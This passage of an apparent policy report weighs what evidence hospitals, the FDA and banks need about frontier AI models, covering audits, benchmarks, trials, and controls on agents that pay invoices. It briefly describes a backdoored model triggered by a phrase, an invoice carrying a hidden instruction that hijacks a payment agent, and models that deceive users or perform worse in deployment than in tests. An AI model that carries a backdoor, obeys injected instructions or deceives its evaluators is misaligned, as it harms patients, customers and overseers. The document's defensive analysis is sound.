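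A certificate that lapses after a material change would alert the hospital, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change for frontier AI. A developer might consider shortening the model's answers a minor saving, even if the shorter answers omit a warning sign and the hospital would consider that dangerous. The hospital's contract should therefore list the changes that the hospital wants to be told about.

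Because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models, Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing governance once or twice a year and reviewing new releases as they happen. For a hospital that expects four updates a year, evidence that the developer tests every update and warns customers about it may be more useful than a good score for the current version.

### Why a high average score can mislead

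*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models can do simple things reliably. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries. All five could solve every group given several attempts, so the lower score reflects inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. One weaker model could also solve nearly every group given several attempts, but it solved only 19 per cent of them consistently.

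A deployer usually needs the consistent result. If the discharge assistant wrote four drafts and one was perfect, the hospital would benefit only if somebody could tell which one. The hospital discharges about 55 patients a day, so even if an average of 97 per cent of drafts were free of errors, more than four days in five would include at least one draft with an error, assuming the errors were independent.

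Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and they tested single answers instead of long tasks, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at ordinary work. Most of the wrong answers (73 per cent) involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. The results are therefore more worrying for a hospital whose assistant reads scanned medication charts than for one whose records are all typed.

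Average accuracy also gives harmless and deadly mistakes equal weight. Wind and colleagues compared two ways of supplying models with reference material. One looked up relevant text in a single step, while the other searched and reasoned in several steps before writing a report for the model. The multi-step method raised average accuracy from 76.0 to 78.1 per cent. But high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6 to 10.3 per cent of answers, and dangerous errors made with high confidence rose from 5.7 to 8.0 per cent. A hospital that chose the method with the higher average accuracy would have got more of both kinds of error.

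### Whether safety belongs to the model or the deployment

Wind and colleagues conclude that, in their tests, safety depended on the deployment. The models' setup explained 45 per cent of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained only 8 per cent. Adding one distracting sentence to good reference notes raised the rate of high-risk errors by about a third, from 2.6 to 3.5 per cent.

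The comparison probably exaggerates how much a deployer can control. In two of the six setups, the models received notes from a clinician who already knew the correct answer, which no hospital could provide for a real patient. More realistic ways of looking up information reduced high-risk errors much less, from 12.0 per cent to about 10 per cent. The 8 per cent figure also leaves out differences between models in the same family, and some of those models are far larger than others. So the study does not show that the choice of model hardly matters.

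Whether a model is safe for patients depends on what information it receives, what it can do and who checks its output. An omission that might be trivial in a meeting summary could be fatal in discharge instructions. This is a strong reason to reject any certificate that describes a model as safe for health care without naming the use.

The main reply is that a fault in the model reaches everyone who builds on it, so fixing it at the source improves many deployments at once, as Brundage and colleagues argue. Suppose a fault makes a model leave an urgent warning out of 1 in 10,000 drafts, and 500 hospitals like the one in the example use it. Together they would produce 10 million drafts a year, about 1,000 of them without the warning. Each hospital would have only about two, and might well assume that a busy nurse had made both mistakes. An auditor who could see reports from all 500 hospitals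 would be much more likely to notice the pattern, and the developer could then fix the fault for everyone.

Local testing is also a poor defence against deliberate tampering. An attacker could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and a hospital's tests would be very unlikely to include that phrase. Auditors with access to the training records and the model's internal workings could search those for signs of tampering, though they might not find any.

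The hardest errors to catch are both rare and specific to one site. For example, a hospital's medication list might update late, which matters only when a doctor changes a patient's blood thinner on the day of discharge. The developer's auditor would never see the list, and a few thousand trials might not include such a patient. The hospital's best protection is a nurse who knows about the delay and has time to check.

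## The evidence health care would need

Several groups decide whether medical AI reaches patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, a category that includes some software. Hospital managers then decide whether to buy the product, clinicians whether to act on its answers, and payers, such as Medicare and private health insurers, whether to cover the cost.

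Suppose a medical software company builds a triage assistant on a frontier model. The assistant uses patients' symptoms to advise emergency department staff whom to see first. The table shows what each decision-maker would most want to know and how much an audit of the frontier developer would help.

| Who decides | Main question | What a developer audit could add |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Is the product safe and effective for its stated use? | Which model version it contains, and the model's known weaknesses |
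| Hospital managers | Does it work here, and what happens to patients' data? | Security, data handling and past incidents |
| Clinicians | When is its advice likely to be wrong? | Notice of changes that could affect the advice |
| Payers | Do patients do better, or does care cost less? | Very little |

Payers would gain the least from an audit because an auditor who examines a developer does not see patients. To find out whether the assistant helps, someone has to compare patients treated with and without it.

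An audit would not supply error rates for different groups of patients either. Suppose the assistant misses 2 per cent of emergencies overall. It could miss 1.5 per cent among the nine-tenths of patients who speak English well and 6.5 per cent among the rest. The auditor could check whether the developer had tested the model in other languages, but the error rates in practice would also depend on the software company's instructions to the model and on the hospital's interpreters.

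Responsibility for privacy is split between the developer and the hospital. An auditor can find out whether the developer stores patients' messages, who can read them and whether it trains new models on them. But the auditor would not know if a nurse had pasted a patient's record into a chatbot that the hospital never approved.

Monitoring after launch is also split between the hospital, which sees what happens to its patients, and the developer, which hears about faults from many customers. An auditor can check how the developer records those faults and how quickly it warns other customers. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that incident reports lack categories specific to AI. If the triage assistant missed a heart attack, the report might describe a delay in treatment without mentioning the model version, so nobody would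 connect it with a similar case elsewhere.

### How the FDA treats products built on frontier models

Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI, MedTech Dive reports. 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* gives the hospital association's count of authorised AI devices as more than 1,240. Over 96 per cent of these reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Equivalence is easier to show for a new tool that measures tumours on scans than for an assistant that can answer almost any question.

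On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, and it states that it does not set expectations for the evidence in future applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and some of the main guidance took several more years.

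For now, the ordinary rules for medical devices apply. Although another company built the model inside the triage assistant, the company that makes the assistant must show that the finished product is safe and effective, and a good score for the model alone would not be enough to show this.

The discussion paper includes a possible way to rank these products by risk on two scales. The first runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The second measures how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. An assistant that estimates waiting times would rank low on both scales, while one that reorders the queue by itself would rank high. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a product's advice less directive.

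The FDA is also considering an evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would run benchmarks of medical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in realistic conditions. One method is shadow deployment, in which the product runs on live cases but staff do not see its advice. A hospital could run the triage assistant this way for a month, then check which emergencies it would have missed.

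The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to judging a product's general "competency" and favors testing the specific tasks it will perform. The Chamber's members include device makers and model developers, who might find narrower tests easier to pass, but the objection is a good one because an assistant could do well in a broad medical exam and still overlook heart attacks in patients without chest pain.

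Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test data, run benchmarks or judge the answers. These third parties would examine the triage assistant, though, and might not see the frontier developer's records.

The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful products to patients sooner, but some faults would be discovered only after they had harmed patients. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

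The FDA does not review much of the AI that hospitals use. Tools for documentation or contacting patients may not count as devices, and some software that supports a clinician's judgment is exempt if the clinician can check the basis for its recommendation. In August 2026, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make permanent its flexibility for decision-support software that gives only one recommendation. If the FDA agreed, hospitals could get this software more easily, but they would have to do more of the checking themselves.

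### What the FDA might learn from the model's developer

A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know how the developer trained or tested it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 did not directly address this problem. The 2026 discussion paper suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File. A frontier developer could voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about a model, then let device makers refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it.

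Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with a drug company that buys its gel capsules from a supplier. The supplier may not want to share its recipe with customers, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule to assess the drug.

Hall Render lists some of what a file could contain: the sources of the training data, known limitations and ways the model fails, performance on health care benchmarks and across patient groups, safeguards, and commitments about updates. The file would save the developer from answering the same questions for every device maker, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use.

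The comparison with capsules is weakest on verification. The FDA can have a laboratory analyse a capsule, but its reviewers cannot easily confirm a developer's list of known failures. The developer could leave out an embarrassing failure or not know about it. A frontier audit could therefore make the master file more useful. For example, if a developer promised 90 days' notice of updates, the auditor could check how much notice customers received for the last four updates.

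An audit could also cover matters that a master file might not. A hospital would want to know about protection against tampering and any record of serious incidents, but Hall Render's examples include neither. Master files are also confidential, so the hospital would have to rely on the FDA's decision about the finished product. With an audit, it could at least read the public summary.

Updates to the frontier model would remain difficult. A device maker can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance. The maker of the triage assistant can plan changes to its own instructions, but it can't describe an update the frontier developer has not designed yet. The FDA has asked how makers should detect these updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract helps only if the developer keeps to it,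 which an auditor can check.

### What hospitals want from the companies

Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the discussion paper drew hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and device companies. The American Hospital Association announced its contribution on 19 October, the last day for comments, in *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In December 2025, the association had asked the FDA to set standards, in proportion to the risk, for how vendors monitor their products after launch. It also wanted help for rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, which may lack the staff and equipment to monitor AI.

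Provider groups more widely want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Providers have an interest in saying so, since responsibility can be expensive, but they are right that a small hospital cannot investigate a frontier model. The company that sells the triage assistant may not be able to investigate the model either, and making that company responsible does not give it access to the developer's records. The makers also cannot see when a hospital's staff stop checking the advice, so it would be a mistake to leave everything to them.

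The same disagreement arose over an earlier consultation on how to monitor AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The National Health Council has asked for records of what went into an AI system, how users interacted with it and when the model changed. Such records could help anyone investigating an error tell whether it began with an update or with a patient's incomplete file.

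ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, has asked the FDA to compare AI with the care a patient would realistically get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In some rural areas, the alternative could be waiting six months or never seeing a doctor.

This is a reasonable way to measure benefit. An AI tool that finds 85 of every 100 skin cancers is worse than a specialist who finds 95, but it could still save lives where there is no specialist. The same tool could do harm in a city hospital that used it to replace specialists. Evidence from comparing a tool with a poor alternative should therefore count only for places where the alternative is that poor.

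### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from what a product is for. It said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model offered without medical claims is unlikely to count as a medical device, but one adapted or promoted for a medical purpose probably does. The maker of the triage assistant would therefore have to satisfy the MHRA, while the frontier developer might not have to, even if thousands of British doctors used its ordinary chatbot.

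In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* explains that these cover matters such as data quality, clinical validation and monitoring, and are not legally binding. They predate the widespread use of frontier models in medicine and are mainly addressed to device makers.

The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do. A device maker in Germany is thus entitled to some of the information that the FDA may collect only from volunteers. But the documentation is the developer's own account. It must cover mostly technical details, such as the model's design and the type of data used to train it, and need not include a history of incidents.

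### What the existing certificates cover

Several organisations now certify how health care providers use AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, launched a certification in June 2026. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) reports that the certification recognises organisations that manage data well, reduce risk and bias, monitor safety and train their staff. It certifies the hospital and does not approve any product.

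The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities on 2 December 2026. Its assessors will look at how a facility governs, deploys and monitors AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). URAC, a nonprofit accreditor, introduced AI accreditation in 2025, with one version for organisations that use AI in health care and another for those that develop it. The developer version could apply to the company that sells the triage assistant, but it is meant for health care products, not for how a frontier developer trains and protects a general-purpose model.

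| Scheme | Examines the provider | Examines the product or its maker | Examines the frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | Yes | No | No |
| ACR accreditation | Yes, in radiology | No | No |
| URAC accreditation | Yes, in the version for users | Yes, in the version for developers | No |
| FDA authorisation | No | Yes, if it is a device | Only what the device maker can supply |
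| Frontier AI audit | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a certified hospital uses an FDA-authorised triage assistant, and an update to the model makes the assistant overlook a common sign of stroke. None of the first four schemes would have checked in advance whether the developer tested its updates for this kind of effect or would warn anyone about them.

This gap matters less for older AI devices, because the company that applies to the FDA usually built the whole system and controls every update. For products built on frontier models, certifiers could narrow the gap without auditing developers themselves. The Joint Commission, for example, could ask hospitals to obtain the summary of a recent developer audit before using a model in care where a mistake could seriously harm someone. A developer could more easily refuse one rural clinic than thousands of hospitals that all needed the same summary.

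### What a large trial can show

The best evidence for medical AI comes from tools that do one narrow job. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system estimated cancer risk from each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

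*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The share of cancers missed at screening therefore fell by about a quarter. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, which would interest payers as well as hospitals.

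The trial also shows how hard it is to measure rare harms. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in women screened with AI and 93 in those screened without it. That is 12 per cent fewer, but with such small numbers the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is good evidence that AI did not make these cancers much more common, but it does not establish that AI made them rarer.

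This evidence shows what happens to patients, which an audit cannot show. It is also strong because the AI had a fixed task and doctors eventually learned which women had cancer. However, the trial tested one AI system in one country, so a hospital elsewhere would still need local testing.

Producing evidence like this for every version of a frontier model would be very difficult. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, but these results didn't appear until January 2026, partly because the researchers had to wait for cancers to emerge between screenings. A developer that updated its model every three months would have released about 12 new versions in that time. A trial could still test an approach, such as having AI decide which scans need a second reader. A hospital would then need other evidence that the current version performs at least as well as the one in the trial.

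### What the first 500 patients can show

Utah is gathering evidence in a very different way. Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

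If the physicians find no harmful errors among the first 100 patients, the 3/*n* rule from the discharge example gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the rate of such errors. They would then stop approving prescriptions in advance, although the evidence would still be consistent with harmful errors for 12 of the next 400 patients. If they find none among the first 500 patients, the bound falls to about 0.6 per cent, so the evidence would still be consistent with harmful errors for 6 in every 1,000 patients when the physicians move to weekly samples.

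The first threshold is fairly easy to pass by luck. An AI that made a harmful error with 1 patient in 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first 100 patients without a harmful error. Its chance of getting through 500 patients would be less than 1 per cent, so the second stage is a much better test.

These figures depend on what the physicians count. If they correct a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it, the patient is not harmed, but the AI has still made the error. The first 100 cases are useful evidence about the AI only if the state counts the corrections too.

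As with the discharge assistant, the bounds are weaker for smaller groups. If 50 of the 500 patients had dark skin, on which redness can be harder to see, the bound for them would be about 6 per cent. A model introduced after the first 450 patients would also reach the final stage with a record of only 50 patients.

These thresholds may be reasonable for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or waste a few weeks, and a patient can stop using the cream. Restricting treatments to a short list probably protects patients more than the review of 500 cases does. Using the same thresholds for blood thinners would be dangerous, because 6 harmful errors per 1,000 patients could cause several deaths.

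Weekly samples are likely to catch a sudden failure but can easily miss a rare one. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 500 was harmful, the sample would include a harmful one only about every 25 weeks. Patients therefore need an easy way to report bad reactions, so that the company does not rely on the sample alone.

Unlike the Swedish trial, the pilot has no randomly chosen comparison group. It can show whether the AI makes obvious mistakes, but not whether its patients recover better or worse than people who see a doctor. Utah could find that out by randomly offering some applicants an ordinary appointment instead. An audit of whichever developer supplies the underlying model would not show how patients fare, though it could show whether the model had changed during the pilot.

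### What a hospital could ask for

A hospital should have good evidence on nearly every item in the table below before a triage assistant affects patients, though it would not need all of it for a tool that drafts letters. Malpractice insurers may ask for some of the same evidence for a triage assistant.

| Evidence | Who can supply it | What should worry the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The model version in the product, and its changes over the past year | Product maker, with confirmation from the developer's auditor | The product maker does not know the version |
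| How much notice customers received of recent updates | Developer audit | The auditor read the policy but did not check any updates |
| Protection of the model against theft and tampering | Developer audit | The auditor had no access to the training systems |
| Whether the developer keeps patients' data or trains on them | Developer audit, backed by a contract | The promise covers a different service from the one the hospital is buying |
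| Serious incidents and what the developer did about them | Developer audit | The developer reports none but has no system for recording them |
| FDA authorisation, if the product is a device | Product maker and the FDA's public records | The authorised use differs from the hospital's planned use |
| Error rates for the intended task, by patient group | Product maker's studies, ideally repeated by someone independent | The maker gives only average accuracy |
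| Whether patients do better than with their usual care | Clinical trial | The trial used an older model, and nobody has compared the two |
| Performance on recent local cases | Hospital's own shadow deployment | Staff removed incomplete or difficult records from the test |
| Errors and overrides after launch | Hospital monitoring, combined with other hospitals' reports | Nobody has the authority to switch the product off |

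## The evidence finance would need

Banks relied on mathematical models for decades before frontier AI, and a bad model can be expensive. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives while a new risk model, which staff ran partly by copying figures between spreadsheets, understated the danger. Because of risks like this, supervisors expect banks to practise model risk management, which means finding out how a model could be wrong and limiting the damage if it is. A bank that uses a frontier developer's model cannot produce all the evidence this requires by itself.

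### What bank supervisors expect

The classic version of model risk management comes from SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Take a scorecard that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Under SR 11-7, a bank would:

- list the scorecard in an inventory, with its purpose, owner and known limits
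- check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions suit that purpose
- have it validated by people who did not build it and who have the skill and authority to demand changes
- compare its predictions with what happened, so that a forecast of 2 per cent defaults in a group where 5 per cent defaulted would prompt an investigation
- monitor it for as long as the bank uses it, because borrowers and the economy change

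On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps these elements but applies them more loosely. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as novel and changing quickly. Banks therefore have more official guidance for a scorecard than for a chatbot. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI and agents under the expectations that apply to everything they do. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to request information about how banks use these tools.

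The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, also have a new set of AI questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

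Statement SS1/23 from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it fits a language model better than the American definition does. The PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that a supplier's model has been validated to the same standard as the bank's own models. A bank probably could not do this for a frontier model without help from the developer or its auditor.

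Singapore's approach covers frontier AI more directly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions, and these include generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

### Where a bank's own knowledge runs out

Suppose a bank wants to use a closed frontier model, available only through the developer's service, to read loan applications from small businesses and estimate the chance of default. The table shows how much of the necessary evidence the bank could gather by itself.

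| Requirement | What the bank can do | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Record the product, its purpose and who is responsible for it | Whether the product name always refers to the same version of the model |
| Conceptual soundness | Check that the estimates respond sensibly to changes in income or debt | What data the developer used, and why the model gives a particular answer |
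| Independent validation | Have its own experts challenge how the bank uses the model | Whether anyone independent has challenged the developer's tests |
| Outcome testing | Compare estimates with actual defaults | Whether the model already knew what happened to past borrowers |
| Monitoring | Track errors and unusual answers | Whether a change came from the applicants or from an unannounced update |

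The American guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold their code, data or methods. It suggests benchmarking against other models when a bank cannot examine a model's theory. The bank could give the same applications to two rival frontier models, but they may agree only because they learned the same mistake from similar training data.

Outcome testing is harder for a frontier model than for a scorecard. A bank would normally test a scorecard on old loans whose outcomes it knows. But a frontier model's training data may include reports of a borrower's bankruptcy, in which case the test would measure memorization instead of prediction. Removing the borrower's name might not help if other details still identify the business.

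The bank could avoid this by testing only loans made after the model's training data ends, but then it has to wait for defaults. If 2 per cent of 500 such loans default in the first year, the bank will have 10 defaults to study. A model that flagged 7 of them in advance could plausibly have a true detection rate between 35 and 93 per cent. By the time the bank has a more precise answer, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

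An auditor with access to the developer could establish when the training data ends, which versions served customers and whether the developer announced its updates. These facts would fill most of the gaps in the inventory and help with testing and monitoring. They would help less with conceptual soundness, because perhaps nobody knows exactly why the model rates one bakery a worse risk than another.

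Banks already find it difficult to get information from powerful suppliers. The American Fintech Council (2026) has asked regulators to accommodate the practical limits banks face when dealing with dominant cloud and AI providers. The request comes from the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which draws on a roundtable that included banks and providers. Both groups would benefit from more lenient supervision, but it would not give banks the missing information, which an audit might provide.

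### Whether a bank can inspect its supplier

Banks in the European Union have a legal basis for demanding access. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers most financial firms, including crypto companies. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. The bank must also have a plan for leaving the supplier.

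These rights may not extend to the frontier developer. Many banks buy access to a model through a cloud company, so their contract is with that company and the developer is a subcontractor. The bank would need matching rights in the cloud company's contract with the developer. It would also need staff who could interpret a training log, and few banks have them.

American banks have to rely more on negotiation. Regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers still applies while they consider a replacement, and comments on the proposal are due by 16 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The regulators also want more oversight of the companies that run banks' core account systems. They say these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, *Regulators propose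 new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

Under the proposed guidance on suppliers, a bank could still use a company that refused site visits or withheld some information, if other factors made up for it. As Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains, banks could also work in a consortium or consider an auditor's findings. A frontier audit could therefore help a bank justify relying on a secretive developer, but the bank would still be liable for what the supplier did on its behalf.

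### Pooled audits and the limits of certificates

In a pooled audit, several customers of the same supplier commission one audit and share the results. Pooled audits are the closest precedent for a frontier AI audit that serves many deployers. European financial firms have used them to examine large cloud companies, some of them through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started in 2017.

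A pooled audit would spread the cost and spare the developer from hosting a separate team for each bank. The auditor would also have better incentives, because it would work for the companies that lose money if a weak developer passes, and the developer could not replace it after a bad report. Some banks might still stay out of the pool and let others pay, but they would have no right to see the full report.

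Cloud audits are a limited precedent because they mostly check whether well-understood controls work, such as backups and restrictions on who can enter a data centre. Frontier AI auditors would also have to look for dangerous model behaviour that nobody has an agreed way to measure. A pooled audit of a developer should therefore be easier for security and incident reporting than for model behaviour.

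Supervisors also limit how much a bank can rely on certificates. Under the EU's detailed rules, a bank can use a supplier's certificates and audit reports, but it cannot rely on them alone over time for critical or important functions. It must check that they cover the right systems, are up to date and come from a competent auditor who tested whether the controls worked in practice. It must also be able to request a wider scope and keep the right to do its own audit. The PRA similarly allows pooled audits and certificates but leaves the bank responsible for deciding whether they are enough.

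These conditions would rule out many frontier audit summaries. An AAL-1 summary might describe three weeks of testing on a version that the developer has since replaced, and leave out the systems that store a bank's data. A European bank could not treat that summary as sufficient evidence for a critical function, even if it were favourable. Developers that want to sell to banks would do better to let customers question the auditor and request extra tests than to offer a seal of approval.

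A permanent body could make this easier for small banks. The law firm Clark Hill describes a proposed American organisation, BISDO, that would certify banks' service providers and monitor them to keep the certifications current. All banks could use the certifications, but community banks would gain the most because they have the fewest people to investigate suppliers.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

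Regulators can also examine the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). They considered how important each company was to the financial system and how easily customers could replace it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

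A designated company has a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. It can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate. The overseer cannot directly force the company to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service.

Google, a frontier developer, already has a designated cloud business, but none of the 19 was a specialist developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This may change, because officials at a Paris meeting on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

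Location could weaken this oversight. Some of the designated companies are European subsidiaries of American groups, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The problem could be worse for a frontier developer that trains its models and keeps its incident records in California.

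In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the regulators' rules for them took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to act.

A developer would be worth auditing even if it were designated under DORA. DORA's overseers focus on whether a supplier could disrupt financial services, for example through an outage or a cyberattack. They may never check whether a model deceives its users or performs worse in deployment than in tests, and a bank may see little of what they find.

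### A staff assistant

The evidence a bank needs depends on what the model can do. An assistant that summarises documents for staff can leak confidential information or mislead someone, but it cannot approve a loan. The bank would mainly need evidence about how the developer handles data. A hospital would need the same evidence, and an auditor could supply it. The bank could then test the assistant on the bank's own documents and restrict which files the assistant can open.

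The assistant's role could gradually expand. A loan officer might start by asking for a summary of an application, then ask for a recommendation, then stop reading the application. The bank would then be using the model to make credit decisions without having tested it for that. Checking how often staff disagree with the assistant would help the bank notice this change.

### Credit decisions

A lender has to explain its decisions. In the United States, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must be able to give the specific main reasons. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data, and that a company cannot refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret.

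The reason a frontier model gives for a decision may not be the real one. The bank can test this by changing the applicant's file. If the model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is high debts, lowering the debts should change the decision. If the model still rejects the applicant, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

A safer design would use the frontier model only to extract facts, such as the applicant's income, and leave the decision to an ordinary scorecard, whose reasons are much easier to establish. The bank would still have to measure extraction errors, because if the model misread an income of £52,000 as £25,000, the bank would be accurately explaining a decision based on a false figure.

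The bank also needs to test for discrimination. It could submit 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests one ethnic group in the first version and another in the second. Suppose the model approves only the first version in 60 pairs, only the second in 30, and treats both alike in the rest. The approval rates differ by 1.5 percentage points. But if names made no difference, the 90 split decisions should divide about evenly, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is about 1 in 500.

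This test would miss discrimination through other details, such as an address in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one group. The bank should also compare approval and default rates across groups of real applicants, where the law lets it collect the data. As with error rates for different groups of patients, an audit of the developer could not replace this local testing.

The EU's AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, subject to requirements for testing, records and human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the EU has revised the Act's timetable. A bank needs evidence on these requirements before the deadline, because other laws already cover explanations and discrimination.

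### Agents that can move money

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Thousands of correct payments would be good evidence that the agent handles ordinary invoices well, but much weaker evidence that it is secure. The 3/*n* rule assumes future cases resemble the tests, but a thief would look for an unusual invoice that fools the agent, perhaps one with an instruction hidden in the text, and then send more like it.

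The bank can limit the damage without understanding the model. If separate software caps the agent's payments at £100,000 a day and staff would notice a fraud within two days, the bank should lose no more than £200,000, even if a thief takes complete control of the agent. The agent must not be able to change the cap. The bank could also require an employee to approve payments to new recipients. The employee should see the original invoice and not only the agent's summary.

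Caps reduce how much a bank needs to know about the developer, because they limit the harm that even a badly flawed model can do. They are less useful for an agent that manages the bank's own cash, because it might have to move hundreds of millions of pounds in an hour. For that kind of agent, the bank would want strong evidence about the model as well as strict controls around it.

The bank also needs logs that show what the agent read, what it did, which version of the model it used and who approved each payment. It should store them where the agent cannot alter them. Finally, it should practise stopping the agent and recovering a payment. A bank can sometimes recall an ordinary transfer if the money is still in the recipient's account, but cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible.

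### The Binance theft

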